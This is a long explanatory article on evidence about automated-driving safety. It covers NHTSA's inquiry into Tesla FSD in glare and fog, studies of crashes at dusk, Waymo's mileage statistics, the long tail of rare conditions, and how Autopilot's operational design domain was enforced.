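Track tests show how a car responds to conditions a tester has chosen, but on public roads a car may meet low sun, fog or dust on an ordinary trip. NHTSA's inquiry into FSD in reduced visibility is the main official record of how a camera-only system performs in such conditions. Researchers have also searched crash databases for signs that automated cars do worse in poor light. Both kinds of evidence start from crashes and lack figures for how far the cars drove in each condition.

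### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

On 17 October 2024, NHTSA's defects office opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD (PE24031) because of four crashes that companies had reported under the agency's standing general order. The order covers crashes of cars with automated driving or Level 2 driver assistance. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002). By then the agency was considering nine crashes, and its estimate of the number of cars involved had grown from 2.4 million to 3.2 million. An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026).

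One of the nine crashes killed a person, and another injured someone. The trade publication Just Auto counted one fatal crash and two injury crashes, probably because NHTSA's summary lists two "injury incidents", one of which appears to be the fatal crash.

NHTSA alleges that FSD failed to detect how far its cameras' view had deteriorated, or detected it too late to warn the driver properly. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system missed common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Fog and direct sun reduce visibility for any camera, and the agency does not treat that alone as the defect.

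A warning that late is almost useless. At 25 metres per second (56 mph), an average driver covers about 28 metres while reacting, and a car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs another 45 metres to stop, so the warning has to come at least 2.9 seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to look up and work out what is wrong needs 4.3 seconds of warning.

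Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. A vehicle ahead in the same lane is the most familiar target for a driving system, unlike the crossing truck at Williston. If NHTSA's account is right, poor visibility was enough to make FSD fail without any unusual object or movement. These crashes are better evidence that visibility matters than the Williston crash, although NHTSA has not published the underlying data.

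Tesla had foreseen poor visibility and built its degradation detection to deal with it, so the dispute is over how well the detection worked. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. The timing suggests that the crash prompted the update, though NHTSA does not say that it did.

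Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though an earlier warning can affect a crash without preventing it. NHTSA has concerns about both the original system and the updated one. In March 2026 it still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. The agency was also examining six more recent crashes. If any of those cars had the update, their data would be a more direct test of it than Tesla's reconstruction of older crashes.

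### How a car is supposed to notice that it can't see

In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla a letter with 24 requests, and the technical ones give some idea of how FSD monitors the quality of its camera images. Software that Tesla calls the "Vision Failsafe" and, in a later version, the "Vision Failsafe Ranker" appears to classify images as usable or degraded. Engineers train it on labelled examples and set a threshold for triggering an alert. NHTSA asked how many of those examples show fog, glare or dust, and how often the software misses degraded images or flags usable ones.

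NHTSA also asked how long the system takes at each step after fog comes into view: recognising the fog, deciding whether to keep driving or hand over, alerting the driver, and disengaging. A delay at any step uses up the few seconds the driver needs to take over. NHTSA asked separately which conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

Needless alerts are as hard to avoid here as needless braking, because visibility is good most of the time. Suppose a car's view is badly degraded for one minute in every thousand, and the software catches 95% of those minutes but also gives an alert in 1% of clear ones. In 100,000 minutes of driving, it gives 95 justified alerts and 999 needless ones, so more than nine in ten are needless. Drivers soon learn to ignore a warning like that. Engineers can raise the threshold, which makes the software more likely to miss real fog, or make the alert less intrusive.

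In 2024, a Tesla update changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asked Tesla for its reasons and for any studies of the effect on drivers. Tesla may have had a good reason, such as too many needless alarms. But drivers will notice a silent message only if they are already looking at the screen, and the Williston driver usually responded only when a chime sounded.

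NHTSA wrote that drivers in the nine crashes "may have been unaware" that conditions had become too difficult for FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in. It listed 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asked whether each one implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla replied to a video a driver had filmed in poor visibility, writing that FSD (Supervised) "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believed that would have little reason to take over in fog.

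Tesla had handed over the "Radar Saves Us" document during the first phase of the inquiry. Electrek's editor thinks it almost certainly contains Tesla's own evidence that radar catches hazards that cameras miss. If he is right, Tesla knew about this weakness and accepted it. But engineers might equally have listed cases where radar helped so that they could improve the cameras before removing the radar. The emails, meeting notes and test records that NHTSA requested would show which explanation is correct.

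### Common conditions, and darkness left out

NHTSA's letter describes glare, fog and airborne dust as "relatively common during vehicle operation". One driver might meet thick fog only a few times a year, but a fleet of 3.2 million cars meets it somewhere on most days, so the manufacturer can't reasonably call such a condition unforeseen.

The agency limits the inquiry to conditions that "the vehicle cannot clear". It explains in a footnote that wipers may clear ordinary rain, headlights may clear darkness, and a camera may cope with some bright light by adjusting its exposure. Ordinary night driving therefore falls mostly outside the inquiry. This limit sensibly keeps the defect case narrow, but headlights clear darkness only as far as they reach, and NHTSA's own braking tests found that new cars still have trouble in low light. The agency's decision about FSD in glare and fog will not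 settle how well the system detects a pedestrian on an unlit road.

### What Tesla has told the public

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, except for those extended to September. A company that fails to answer fully can be fined up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million. No recall, decision to close the case or public version of the answers had come to light by early December 2026.

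A public version might not help much. US rules let a company mark material as confidential business information and file a second copy with that material blacked out. In a separate inquiry, NHTSA asked Tesla 21 questions about the Cybercab, its car built for driverless taxi service. Rivers (2026) reported in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that Tesla's public reply contained no information.

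Tesla also redacts its crash reports. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Teslas that stopped in live freeway lanes at night in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles hit them, and both Tesla drivers died. Tesla confirmed in its reports that a driver-assistance system was on and that the cars were at a standstill. It blacked out the description of events, the software version and the field that would show whether the car was inside its operational design domain.

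Without those entries, outsiders cannot tell why the two cars stopped. The software might have reacted to something harmless, or it might have stopped the car because the driver was no longer responding. If a false alarm caused a death, phantom braking would look much more serious than it did when NHTSA closed its inquiry with no recorded crashes. Tesla has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, but disclosing whether a car was in fog or had stopped for a shadow would reveal little about them.

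*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) reported three more deaths with one of these systems engaged, again based on redacted federal records. Regulators elsewhere can be just as secretive. According to Popa, the Dutch authority that approved FSD (Supervised) in April 2026 sealed its safety review at Tesla's request.

### Why nine crashes do not give a rate

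Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars do not show that the problem is tiny. The 3.2 million are cars equipped with FSD, and some of their owners may hardly use it. The nine are only the crashes that NHTSA knows about, so the figure is best read as a minimum. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD on, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting for part of the period.

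Of the nine, two came from the manufacturer and seven from crash reports under the standing general order or from the press. None came from an owner's complaint, and NHTSA's list of complaints behind the engineering analysis is empty, whereas the phantom-braking inquiry involved thousands of reported incidents. This difference is weak evidence of which fault is more common, because owners notice when a car brakes for nothing but have no reason to notice that it failed to warn of fog unless something is in the way. Complaints are therefore much less useful for finding missed warnings than for finding false alarms.

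NHTSA has asked Tesla for better mileage figures, covering each month since July 2024 and separating miles driven on FSD, Autopilot, cruise control and manual driving. With those figures the agency could calculate crashes per mile on FSD. They would not cover the fatal crash in November 2023. They also would not include the number of miles driven in fog or glare, which NHTSA would need, along with the number of crashes, to calculate how much more dangerous FSD becomes in those conditions.

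The letter's crash count includes any crash in which FSD was on at any moment from 15 seconds before the crash began. This makes the count more reliable, because a driver who grabs the wheel two seconds before impact switches the system off, and a narrower rule would record that crash as one under manual control.

### Crashes at dawn and dusk

Without mileage data, researchers can still compare crashes of automated cars with crashes of ordinary cars. The best-known study of this kind is *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024). It covers 2,100 crashes of vehicles with driving automation, about half of them Level 4 and half Level 2, and just over 35,000 crashes of ordinary cars. The data run from 2016 to 2022 and come mainly from California, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study compares safety of autonomous vehicles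 versus human-driven vehicles* (2024).

For the main analysis, the researchers matched each of 548 crashes of Level 4 vehicles in California with five crashes of ordinary cars. The matched crashes happened at the same place, or within five miles on a similar kind of road, and the analysis also controlled for the day of the week and the time of day. This removes many of the differences between a robotaxi's driving in central San Francisco and a commuter's on a rural highway. The researchers then tested which features distinguished the Level 4 crashes from their matches.

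| Feature of the crash | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dawn or dusk | 5.25 | 2.55 to 10.79 |
| Vehicle was turning | 1.99 | 1.42 to 2.78 |
| Rear-end collision | 0.46 | 0.32 to 0.66 |
| Rain | 0.34 | 0.20 to 0.58 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that the feature was more common in crashes of automated cars than in crashes of ordinary cars. Suppose 20 automated and 40 ordinary cars crash at dusk, a ratio of 0.5, while 100 automated and 1,000 ordinary cars crash at other times, a ratio of 0.1. The odds ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.1, or 5.

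Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that sensors and recognition software may not adapt quickly enough to changing light, and that long shadows and reflections may cause errors. This is plausible given how low sun affects cameras. But people often quote the result as a different claim, that automated cars are five times as likely as human drivers to crash at dusk. Abdel-Aty and Ding encourage that reading in their abstract, where they describe automated cars' crashes as occurring "more frequently" than those of human drivers in these conditions.

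The difference is easiest to see in symbols. Let *R* be a group's crash rate per mile at dusk divided by its rate at other times, and let *M* be its miles at dusk divided by its miles at other times. With A for automated cars and H for human drivers,

odds ratio = (*R*<sub>A</sub> × *M*<sub>A</sub>) ÷ (*R*<sub>H</sub> × *M*<sub>H</sub>)

The study measures the left side but has no data for either *M*. If the automated cars did five times as large a share of their driving at dusk as the human drivers did, the odds ratio would be 5 even if dusk made no difference to anyone's safety. Matching by time of day should make so large a gap unlikely, but two crashes at 6:30 p.m. on the same street differ in light mainly because they happened at different times of year. Part of the result may therefore depend on the months in which test fleets were most active.

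Even if both groups did the same share of their driving at dusk, the odds ratio would only compare how much worse each group gets between daylight and dusk. Suppose human drivers crash four times per million miles at any hour, and automated cars crash 0.5 times in daylight and 2.6 times at dusk. The odds ratio would be about 5, yet the automated cars would still be safer than human drivers at dusk. Abdel-Aty and Ding acknowledge in their methods that direct comparisons of crashes are not yet viable because the two groups' exposure is so unequal. In their supplement, they call the number of crashes per distance travelled "crucial".

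The result also rests on few crashes. In the full data, only 3.5% of the automated crashes happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.9% of the ordinary ones. At 3.5%, about 19 of the 548 matched crashes would have happened then, which explains why the interval is so wide. The raw percentages also run in the opposite direction to the odds ratio. Matching should improve on them, because they mix Level 2 with Level 4 vehicles and different kinds of places, but the dusk effect appears only after statistical adjustment. Abdel-Aty and Ding ran a second model on the full data, which also linked dawn and dusk with automated crashes. That offers some reassurance, though the model uses many of the same records.

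In rear-end collisions between automated and ordinary vehicles, the ordinary vehicle hit the automated one 252 times and was hit 67 times. Of the automated vehicles that hit an ordinary one, 72% were in conventional mode, with a person driving. Some of the extra crashes at dusk could therefore be the fault of people who failed to see a slow or hesitant test car in front of them. Abdel-Aty and Ding list as a limitation that it is difficult to work out exactly which system was active in a crash.

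The records also come from different sources. Ordinary crashes come from a state database of traffic collisions, and crashes of automated vehicles come from reports that companies must file. Drivers often settle a scraped bumper without calling the police, so the database probably misses many minor collisions that companies have to report. This matters less for the dusk result than for the study's broad finding that automated vehicles are safer in most situations, and especially for its very low odds ratio for fatal crashes. Minor collisions would distort the comparison by light only if they were unusually common, or unusually well reported, at dusk.

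*Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* summarises a study by Tu and colleagues that compared the causes of automated vehicles' crashes in road tests with the causes of human drivers' crashes. This study too found that automated vehicles coped poorly with low light, as well as with complex traffic and awkward bends and slopes. Because the two studies used different methods, their agreement gives some reason to think the problem is real, though neither gives a believable figure for its size.

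### Measuring pedestrian braking without mileage

Studies of automatic emergency braking (AEB) have the same problem, because crash records do not show how far each car drove in the dark. Researchers sometimes use a method called induced exposure, in which they estimate relative distance driven from a type of crash that the braking system should not affect. Kullgren and colleagues used the number of times a car had been hit from behind in their study of braking for pedestrians and cyclists. A car that spends more time on the road should be hit from behind more often, whether or not it can detect a pedestrian in front.

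The method works well for comparing driving in different light, because the number of collisions from behind in the dark can stand in for the number of miles driven in the dark. These invented figures show how the method works and why its results need careful interpretation.

| Light | Cars with pedestrian braking: pedestrians hit / times hit from behind | Cars without it | Estimated reduction | 95% interval |
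|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 60 / 1,000 | 90 / 1,000 | 33% | 7% to 52% reduction |
| Dark, no street lighting | 19 / 100 | 20 / 100 | 5% | 52% reduction to 89% increase |

The benefit is clear in daylight, but the estimate for darkness is close to zero, and a researcher would report no significant effect. The confidence interval for darkness includes an effect as large as the one in daylight, so the data are consistent both with a system that works just as well at night and with one that does nothing. Most databases contain few crashes on unlit roads, which may be the only reason the effect is not significant. Track tests are more informative here, since NHTSA and IIHS have watched cars hit dummies in the dark.

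The stand-in can also be wrong. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues cite a larger analysis with real mileage, which found that cars with AEB may be hit from behind slightly less often than other cars. If the true difference were 5%, the method would underestimate how far those cars had driven and make their braking look about 5% less effective than it is. They think the method is a poor fit for driverless cars, because these cars control all of their own driving, so hardly any type of crash is sure to be unaffected.

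### Waymo's miles

Scanlon and colleagues all work for Waymo, and their paper is mostly about what a fair comparison between driverless cars and human drivers requires. The standing general order requires companies to report crashes but not mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from those reports alone. Waymo has published its mileage since late 2024, along with extra details of each crash. According to the paper, Waymo was the only company that had released enough data for rigorous analysis by December 2025. The argument favors the researchers' employer, but they are right that nobody can check a company's safety record if it withholds its mileage.

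A fair comparison with human drivers has to account for where the cars drove, because some miles are more dangerous than others. The paper describes a study by Chen and colleagues of an automated fleet in San Francisco. During early testing, the fleet drove in areas where human drivers crashed less often than the county average. After the commercial launch, it moved into busier streets, where the human crash rate was over 30% above the average. Suppose the county average is 4 crashes per million miles and the right benchmark for those streets is 5.2. A fleet with a rate of 4.5 would look 12% worse than human drivers if compared with the county average, but 13% better if compared with the benchmark for those streets.

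Another common mistake is to compare counts of different things. Official statistics often count crashes, while a company counts its own vehicles that crashed. If 100 collisions between two cars happen in 100 million miles of traffic, the rate is one crash per million miles but two crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's rate of crashed vehicles would look twice as bad as it should if compared with the first number.

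A fair comparison with human drivers should adjust for light as well as place. A taxi fleet that works late does more of its driving in the dark than most commuters do, so its night miles should be compared with human night miles. Waymo publishes total miles for each small square of the map, which lets researchers adjust for busy streets but not calculate a crash rate for darkness. The company's overall record, now well over 200 million miles, therefore can't show whether its cars lose some of their advantage after sunset.

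Waymo could fill this gap more easily than anyone studying ordinary cars. Its vehicles record their position and the time, which are enough to calculate the height of the sun. Scanlon and colleagues point out that many of the factors that affect crash rates can be worked out from where and when a fleet drove. They worry about privacy if companies release detailed trips, but a table of total miles in daylight, twilight and darkness would reveal nothing about any passenger. The same table would be harder to produce for human drivers, because estimates of how far people drive in each condition are much rougher, and would be rougher still for fog or glare.

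The paper also warns that more data makes it easier to mislead. A company that can divide its crashes by light, weather, road and severity can wait until one result looks good and publish that one. Scanlon and colleagues recommend that companies publish their benchmarks and choose their reporting periods before they see the results. A breakdown by light would be most useful if Waymo committed to it in advance.

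### Failures that drivers correct

Better mileage would not reveal the failures of Level 2 systems that drivers correct in time, since these usually leave no public record. If drivers catch a fraction *p* of the system's failures, then

crashes = failures × (1 − *p*)

If drivers catch 99% of failures, nine crashes would correspond to 900 failures. If the drivers become slightly less attentive and catch 98%, the crashes double to 18, although the software has not changed. A low crash count can therefore reflect a capable system, careful drivers or both.

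Poor visibility makes this worse, because fog and glare affect the driver as well as the cameras. Suppose fog doubles the rate at which the system fails and also doubles the share of failures that the driver misses, from 1% to 2%. Crashes per mile then rise fourfold, and attributing the whole increase to the cameras would overestimate their sensitivity to fog by a factor of two. In ordinary darkness on a familiar road, the driver may cope well and correct most of the system's mistakes before they cause crashes.

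California collects some data on failures that end without a crash. Companies testing automated vehicles there report disengagements, in which the system gives up control or the test driver takes it. Dixit and colleagues, cited by Abdel-Aty and Ding, attributed 56% of the disengagements they studied to system failures and about 27% to the driver's own decision. The counts are a poor way to rank companies because test drivers differ in how soon they step in, but they do include failures that someone caught. The equivalent for FSD would be a count of how often drivers take over in clear air, glare, fog and darkness, with the miles driven in each.

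Driverless taxis have nobody at the wheel to correct their mistakes, so their crashes measure the system more directly than crashes of cars with drivers do. Operators can still keep the taxis off the road in bad conditions. Parking them during thick fog protects passengers, but the resulting lack of crashes isn't evidence of how well the cars can see in fog.

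## How rare conditions add up

Calculating a crash rate requires mileage, but the rate is unreliable when it is based on very few crashes. Tesla's statement on the Williston crash, reprinted by Traffic Technology Today, called it the first known death in just over 130 million miles on Autopilot. Tesla compared this with one death per 94 million miles for all vehicles in the United States and about one per 60 million worldwide. At face value, these figures put Autopilot's death rate 28% below the US average.

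### What one death can show

The number of deaths over a given distance varies by chance, following a Poisson distribution. If a system averages λ deaths over that distance, the chance of exactly *k* deaths is *e*<sup>−λ</sup>λ<sup>*k*</sup>/*k*!. At 95% confidence, one observed death is compatible with any λ from 0.025 to 5.57. If λ were lower, the chance of any deaths would be less than 2.5%, and if it were higher, the chance of one or none would be less than 2.5%.

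Dividing 130 million miles by those two numbers gives a true rate between one death per 23 million miles and one per 5 billion. Autopilot could therefore have been anywhere from four times as deadly as average US driving to more than 50 times safer. If it had been exactly as deadly as the average, the expected number of deaths over 130 million miles would have been 1.4, with a 60% chance of one or none.

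A second death the following week would have cut Tesla's figure to one death per 65 million miles, worse than the US average. Tesla also wrote that Autopilot with an attentive driver brings a "statistically significant improvement in safety", but the only crash data in its statement was the one death, which cannot support that claim.

More miles would make the rate more precise without making the comparison fair. Tesla's cars were nearly new, while the US figure includes vehicles of every age. Kalra and Paddock note in their 2016 RAND Corporation report, *Driving to Safety*, that US deaths fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, largely because of better vehicle design. The US figure also includes motorcycles, whose death rate is about 20 times the average. The manual reserved Autopilot's steering for highways, so if owners followed it, Autopilot's miles came mostly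 from easier roads. A person was also supposed to be watching the whole time, so the record reflects the driver and the system together.

### How many miles would be enough

When a fleet has had no deaths, statisticians can use the rule of three to put an upper limit on its death rate. If an event has not happened in *n* miles, its true rate is, at 95% confidence, no more than about 3/*n* per mile. This is because the chance of seeing no events when λ are expected is *e*<sup>−λ</sup>, which falls to 5% when λ is about 3. So 300 million miles without a death rules out, at 95% confidence, a rate above about one per 100 million miles.

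Kalra and Paddock calculated that, at the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Estimating a death rate to within 20% takes much longer. The uncertainty, as a fraction of the rate, is about 1.96 ÷ √*x* after *x* deaths, so the estimate requires 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. A test with an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement on human drivers would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before putting them on sale.

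The time depends on fleet size, however. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Kalra, 2016) pointed out that 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in six weeks. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance, so even zero deaths would barely count as evidence. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes and does not report them separately.

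But the billions of miles in the RAND report are for showing small improvements. If driverless cars cut deaths by 80%, close to Waymo's reduction in injury crashes, a test over about 580 million miles would have an 87% chance of showing that they were safer than human drivers. The cars would pass if they had no more than two deaths over that distance, compared with about six for human drivers. Quartz (2026) put Waymo's total at just over 220 million miles in March. The company is adding about 50 million miles a quarter, and at that rate it could reach 580 million around the start of 2028.

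Waymo's cars have been in about 180 injury crashes, already enough to estimate their injury-crash rate to within about 15%. In a September 2026 post, Waymo called its injury data "unequivocal", with much better grounds than Tesla had when it used the word in 2016. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, an independent count over about 50 million miles, also found 81% fewer injury crashes.

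Waymo lists a 100% reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths in three cities, because it has had none there. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the crash rate after zero crashes is about three divided by the miles driven, so the limit is higher in cities where Waymo has driven fewer miles.

| City | Driverless miles | Crashes expected from human drivers | Highest rate still possible, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
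|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Los Angeles, the zero is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers. In Austin the evidence is borderline, and in Atlanta the cars could still be less safe than human drivers.

These calculations assume that all the miles describe the same system. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that every software update or change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. Waymo pools all its releases because splitting them would leave too few miles for each. If only the latest 50 million miles counted, a record of no deaths would rule out only rates above one per 17 million miles. The human benchmark is uncertain too. Waymo estimates that the human rate of serious crashes is almost four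 times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, and advises against comparing its cars with a national average.

### The long tail

Rare conditions matter because there are so many of them. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of unusual condition, such as a loose horse or a mattress in the lane, and a car encounters each kind once in 100 million miles. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would wait 10,000 years, on average, for any particular one. But together they occur once every 10,000 miles (100 million ÷ 10,000), so that driver encounters an average of one a year. Engineers call this collection of individually rare conditions the long tail.

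Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, argues that fixing failures one at a time may never be enough to deal with such a tail. Whether it is enough depends on how many kinds of conditions the risk is spread across. The table compares two tails that both produce a surprise every 10,000 miles at first, assuming that engineers permanently fix each kind of condition once a car has met it.

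| Tail | Kinds met after 300 million miles | Distance between new surprises by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 kinds, each once in 100 million miles | 95% | 200,000 miles |
| 1 million kinds, each once in 10 billion miles | 3% | 10,300 miles |

The same effort improves the cars twentyfold with the first tail but hardly at all with the second. Koopman (2018) gives a similar example in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, where a car meets an unsafe surprise every million miles. If there are 100,000 kinds of surprise, a billion miles of testing and fixing increases the distance between surprises to only 1.01 million miles.

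A tail could be that long because ordinary things combine in many ways. Twenty features that may each be present or absent make about a million combinations (2²⁰). Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a stop sign on a pole with a person's hand on it. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign around.

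Nobody has shown which kind of tail real roads have, and Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on a 2018 slide. A company could find out by checking its own logs for how quickly new surprises give way to repeats. If the tail is very long, Koopman argues in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a car also needs to detect when it is facing a surprise, so that it can stay safe without understanding it.

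### Why rare events are hard to learn from

A car's software can encounter a rare condition and still not learn it. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that rarity itself weakens learning. A neural network learns in small steps. At each step, training software calculates how every example in a batch would change the network's settings, then averages those changes. In Liu and Feng's model, uneventful driving adds only noise to the average, and all the useful information about safety comes from a small share ρ of dangerous examples.

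Liu and Feng compare the average over all training examples with one that leaves out the uneventful examples' contributions. They prove that the full average has at least 1/ρ times the variance, where ρ is the fraction of examples that are dangerous, assuming that dangerous and uneventful examples affect the network's settings equally strongly. If one example in a million is dangerous, the variance is at least a million times as large, and the network needs at least a million times as much data to compensate. Liu and Feng say the assumption fits best at the start of training. A network that already drives well on empty roads has little left to correct there, so the actual increase in variance is probably smaller.

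Testing has the same weakness, since a car as safe as a human driver would have a fatal crash only about once every 100 million miles. Liu and Feng suggest training mainly on dangerous events, building systems that can reason about danger from ordinary driving, or using roadside sensors and shared data to make dangerous events rarer. The first approach requires data on near misses as well as crashes, because the network has to learn both how to avoid a crash and what leads to one.

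In 2022 they also wrote that automated cars were still significantly less safe than human drivers. Waymo's injury record has since made that claim outdated, so rare conditions have slowed progress but not prevented it.

### Bigger fleets, simulation and broader training

One reply to Koopman is that larger fleets encounter rare conditions sooner. A fleet that drives 50 million miles a quarter will encounter a condition that occurs once in 100 million miles about twice a year. Waymo says its fleet now regularly encounters pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars and drivers running red lights.

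In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco stalled hundreds of Waymo's cars and blocked traffic across the city, although the company had reported 100 million driverless miles by that July, according to *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*. Miles are a poor measure of experience with citywide events, because hundreds of cars caught in the same power cut give engineers only one power cut to learn from. Stopping is often a sensible response to a surprise, but it causes a new problem when hundreds of cars do it together.

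The other failure involved school buses, which are common. Koopman cites a March 2026 report in *Wired* that a school district tried and failed to help Waymo train its cars to stop for them. More examples do not help if the software does not learn the right behavior from them. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the Long Tail* likewise warns of diminishing returns from simply collecting more data, though Mobileye sells an alternative, a set of tools for finding and training on the failures that matter most.

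Simulation can produce rare events on demand. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) proposes measuring how close each simulated drive comes to a collision, then estimating how often that margin would fall below a safe limit in normal traffic. This avoids defining "correct" driving for every case, such as whether a car may run a red light to escape an out-of-control truck. However, the estimate can be no more accurate than the traffic model it uses. A simulator can find dangerous combinations of things its designers included, but it cannot produce a kind of object or behaviour they left out.

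Evidence from 2026 supports using simulation for conditions that developers can foresee. Ma and colleagues' planner hit far fewer hidden road users after retraining on inserted encounters, but the researchers already knew which encounters to insert. Koopman expects generative AI to help by producing unusual combinations of conditions for training, but probably not enough.

The most ambitious reply is that a model trained broadly enough will handle scenes that were not in its training data. Tech Brew (2026) quotes one proponent, Olson, as saying that learning by rote takes hundreds of millions of miles, while a system that can reason about how people behave needs far less data. Waymo's expansion offers some support, since its injury rates are also far below the human benchmark in newer markets such as Austin and Atlanta. But Waymo maps its streets in advance, and those cities have much in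 common with the ones where it already operated.

Other results from 2026 are less encouraging. For example, Xie and colleagues' detectors scored poorly in a motorway work zone after training on general driving data. Mobileye's *Driving the Long Tail* gives one reason end-to-end systems may generalise poorly. A network that learns only from what drivers did can pick up shortcuts, such as stopping when nearby cars stop without learning why, and this shortcut fails when there are no other cars to copy.

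Waymo's cars can also send a confusing scene to remote staff to interpret, which the company says is part of the reason it has been able to expand safely. Koopman considers these staff essential, but points out that they can help only if the car detects that it cannot interpret the scene, which machine-learning systems often fail to do. The low injury rates therefore show that cars with remote help can handle rare conditions on mapped city streets well enough to injure fewer people than human drivers do. They do not show whether the software could do this alone, or how rare conditions affect deaths.

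### Does a crossing truck belong in the tail?

Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in a system's training data, however common it is on the road. By that definition, a crossing truck was an edge case for the 2015 Tesla, whose camera software was trained on the rear ends of vehicles. This classification depends on the choice of training data, not on how often trucks cross roads.

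Engineers knew about the condition long before the crash, because they had included it in a test plan. The track research reported in 2011 had begun in 2007, according to NHTSA (2017). When NHTSA reviewed other Autopilot crashes, it listed crossing-path collisions among situations "known to be outside" what such systems could handle at the time.

Crossing traffic is also common. By Waymo's estimate, human drivers covering the same 271 million miles would have had just over 1,000 injury crashes. The largest group, 404, would have been collisions with other vehicles at intersections. Waymo's cars had 15 such collisions. A system designed for crossing traffic can evidently deal with it, although these collisions were on city streets, where speeds are lower than at Williston.

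Any crash looks rare if it is described in enough detail. A white trailer with a high floor, seen side-on against a bright sky, is less common than a white trailer alone. But these details make the condition that caused the crash rarer only if the car would have braked without them, and NHTSA's track tests suggest it would not have.

A system can fail every time it meets a rare hazard and still have a low death rate. Suppose that once every 100,000 miles a vehicle cuts across closely enough to require braking, the system never brakes for it, and the driver fails to react once in 1,000 times. There would be one collision per 100 million miles, which is not far from the figure Tesla published.

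## Stating and enforcing the operational design domain

Crossing traffic is common on highways with side roads and very rare on freeways. Tesla could therefore have kept Autopilot away from most crossing trucks, without improving its sensors, by programming it not to run on roads like the one near Williston. The company had written in the owner's manual that the automatic steering, Autosteer, was intended for roads "where access is limited by entry and exit ramps". But the software let drivers use Autosteer wherever it detected lane markings.

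### What the 2016 car enforced

The NTSB distinguishes hard constraints, which the software imposes automatically, from soft constraints, which drivers only read about in the manual or on the screen, and the car in the Williston crash had both.

| Condition | Type of constraint | What happened in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's seat belt | Hard | Autopilot would not start unless it was latched |
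| Lane markings | Hard | Autosteer would not start without them |
| Unknown speed limit | Hard | Cruise control held the car to 45 mph |
| Response to warnings | Hard | The car slowed to a stop if the driver ignored all of them |
| Hands on the wheel at all times | Soft | The driver could let go for minutes before a warning |
| Roads with ramps only | Soft | Autosteer also worked on other roads |
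| No city streets, cyclists or pedestrians | Soft | Cruise control also worked there |

The software already used the type of road, but only to limit speed. The driver spent the first part of his trip on State Road 24, which Tesla's software classed as "non-preferred" because it has no centre divider. He kept his cruise speed set at 70 mph there for almost 29 minutes, but the software allowed only 65 mph, 5 mph above the speed limit. On US Highway 27A, a "preferred" road, it would have allowed 90 mph.

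A lock-out based on these two categories would not have helped at Williston, because the crash happened on a preferred road. Tesla would have had to separate roads by whether traffic could enter from the side, as it did in the manual. Traffic could enter from the side on both roads of the trip, so a lock-out that followed the manual would have kept Autopilot off for all 37 minutes that the driver used it.

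The written limit was also unclear. Elsewhere in the manual, Tesla said Autosteer was for "highways and limited-access roads", and Christopher Hart of the NTSB's board pointed out that US-27A is arguably a highway. Hart added that very few owners read the manual, and that even fewer people who borrow the car do. Anyone who did read it would have found 16 warnings and 4 cautions in ten pages on driver assistance.

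### The NTSB's recommendations

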